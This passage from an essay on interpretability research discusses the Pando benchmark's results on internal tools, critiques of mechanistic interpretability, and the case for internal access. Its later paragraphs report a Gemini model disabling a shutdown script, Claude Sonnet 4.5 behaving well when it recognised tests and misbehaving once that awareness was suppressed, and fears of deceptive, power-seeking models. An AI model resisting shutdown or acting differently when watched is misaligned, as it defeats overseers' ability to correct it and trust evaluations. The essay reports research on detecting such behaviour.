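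Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let D be the queries and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Write Acc for the accuracy of the best possible predictor, averaged over the random choice of rules and inputs. Their Proposition 1 states that

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

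Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The lower limit is zero because a predictor can always ignore W. The upper limit takes four steps:

1. If "yes" has probability p, the best guess is the likelier answer, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|.
2. If the tool's output changes the probability from p to q, accuracy rises by at most |q − p| on average.
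3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that |q − p| is at most √(½ KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions.
4. The average of KL over all cases is I, and an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

For example, if I is 0.02, the tool can add at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If a model's description of its rule is complete and correct, V and X already determine Y, so I is zero and internal access can't improve the best possible prediction. A study that doesn't prompt the model for this description could therefore credit an internal tool with discovering information that was already available without it.

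Zhong and colleagues conclude that any gain from a tool must come from information missing from the queries and the explanation. This would follow if GPT-5.1 were a perfect predictor, but it isn't. They also tested a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten known decisions, and let the rest vote. Without internal access, the program was 77.1% accurate with no explanation, 76.3% with faithful explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, which is about as good as GPT-5.1 with plain gradients.

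The program had an advantage because it could assume that the rule was a decision tree. Still, its results show that GPT-5.1 didn't extract all the information in the ten queries. Some of the gain from gradients could therefore have come from helping GPT-5.1 use the queries better, rather than from new information.

### Why most of the internal tools didn't help

To find out what the tools' scores measured, Zhong and colleagues examined five two-valued fields in the 80 car-buying models that had no explanation training. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which field was scored, which value it had, and whether the model's rule used it. If a tool is useful, whether the rule used the field should account for much of the variation.

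| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most active patterns | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder, active but generally rare patterns | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, patterns chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A pattern described as "car brands and models" is active whenever a car's brand appears in the prompt, whether or not the model's decision depends on the brand. Zhong and colleagues describe this as the difference between representing the task and computing the decision. RelP's average score for "condition" clearly distinguished models that used it (9.0) from models that ignored it (2.5).

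The test disadvantaged the autoencoders in two ways. Other researchers had trained them on the original Gemma, not the fine-tuned copies. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the copies closer to the original, but it didn't help. The scores also counted only patterns whose descriptions named a field, so a relevant pattern with a vague description would not have counted.

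Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. It tried 78 versions and reached 82.7% on the car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for RelP. It found no new source of information inside the models.

### What Pando leaves open

Pando provides good evidence for giving auditors gradients, but poor evidence that a description of a model's internal patterns predicts its behaviour better than scores for its inputs. The results could easily be mistaken for support for either side, because RelP and gradients are feature attribution methods that need internal access.

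The tools did not include masking methods. Scoring ten fields on each of ten inputs would have taken about 100 extra queries even with leave-one-out, more than the fixed budget allowed. But Zhong and colleagues did use masking to establish which fields mattered. They replaced each field's value 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the output changed noticeably in more than 1% of cases. This recovered the fields in the planted trees. Black-box replacement can find the right fields when queries are plentiful, but we don't know how it would compare with RelP at 100 or 200 queries.

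Pando also provides little evidence about whether masked inputs must resemble natural data, because its numeric fields take random values across their whole range. Replacing one of those values is unlikely to produce a strange input, such as a husband who has never married.

The models were small, their rules were simple, and the prompt named every field that could matter. Zhong and colleagues think the failures are still informative, because a tool that fails under easy conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. The argument is reasonable for a tool meant to predict decisions from known fields, but it applies less clearly to a tool meant to find something nobody thought to list, such as a hidden goal, because the analyst in Pando has the full list from the start.

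### Is mechanistic interpretability worth the effort?

Some critics would have expected Pando's results. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare explaining a model by its neurons to predicting the weather by tracking every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, and they doubt anyone could compress it into an explanation a person can grasp without losing the unusual cases, which are often where the danger is. This is a good argument against hoping for a short and complete account of a model, but an auditor who wants to know whether gender affects hiring decisions doesn't need one.

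Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from experience is stronger. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Other researchers thought they had found what a neuron in BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished with a different set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field deserves fewer resources. However, they object to explaining models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, which also requires internal access.

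Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind became more sceptical of their own autoencoder methods after testing them on detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. Some requests were disguised in ways absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect. A classifier that used about 20 autoencoder patterns could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, similarly found that simpler methods matched autoencoders at jobs such as spotting poor-quality data. Linear probes also need internal access, so Smith and colleagues' result favours one internal method over another.

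Sometimes a simpler method that needs no internal access also works well. In one project, researchers used autoencoder patterns to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher on the project, later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. He concluded that internal methods beat simple alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought.

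Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, in which a Gemini model sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told it would be shut down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The researchers no longer think, as they once did, that internal methods are inherently more rigorous.

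The Gemini case doesn't show that a model's reasoning is generally trustworthy. In Pando, relying on misleading explanations made predictions slightly worse than ignoring them. The Gemini researchers had good grounds for their conclusion because they tested the explanation by changing the prompt.

The same essay also gives one of the best examples for internal access. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the activations from a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, which more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

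The 8% figure is still uncertain, because the subtraction may have put the model into an unnatural state. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to show that removing the awareness, rather than a side effect, changed the behaviour. The experiment is better evidence that the 0% was misleading than that the true rate was 8%.

Some researchers think safety requires internal evidence, mainly because models might be deceptive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that training could produce models that deceive people and seek power, and that this would be hard to prove without seeing what they were thinking. A deceptive model is the hardest case for black-box testing, since it might behave well on every input an auditor tries. Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan for AI within five to ten years. Current tools may not be able to supply the evidence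 needed, since most of them failed on Pando's models, which were far simpler.

Defenders of interpretability research also point to its practical successes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several discoveries that led to better models, including one about vision transformers and one about how language models copy earlier text. These discoveries counter the claim that the research has been useless, although improving a model is different from checking whether it is safe.

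Marks makes the narrower case that internal methods are most valuable when no available data can separate good behaviour from bad. For example, one model might give the answers it represents internally as true, while another gives the answers its users believe. If the users are usually right, the two models give nearly the same answers, and an auditor who doesn't know the truth can't pick out the cases where they differ. Examining the model's internals might show which of the two she has. One person who replied to Marks doubted that this problem would arise often, because developers who put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability could usually find examples that separate the two. Another thought that black-box methods often give good enough explanations today but might not in the future.
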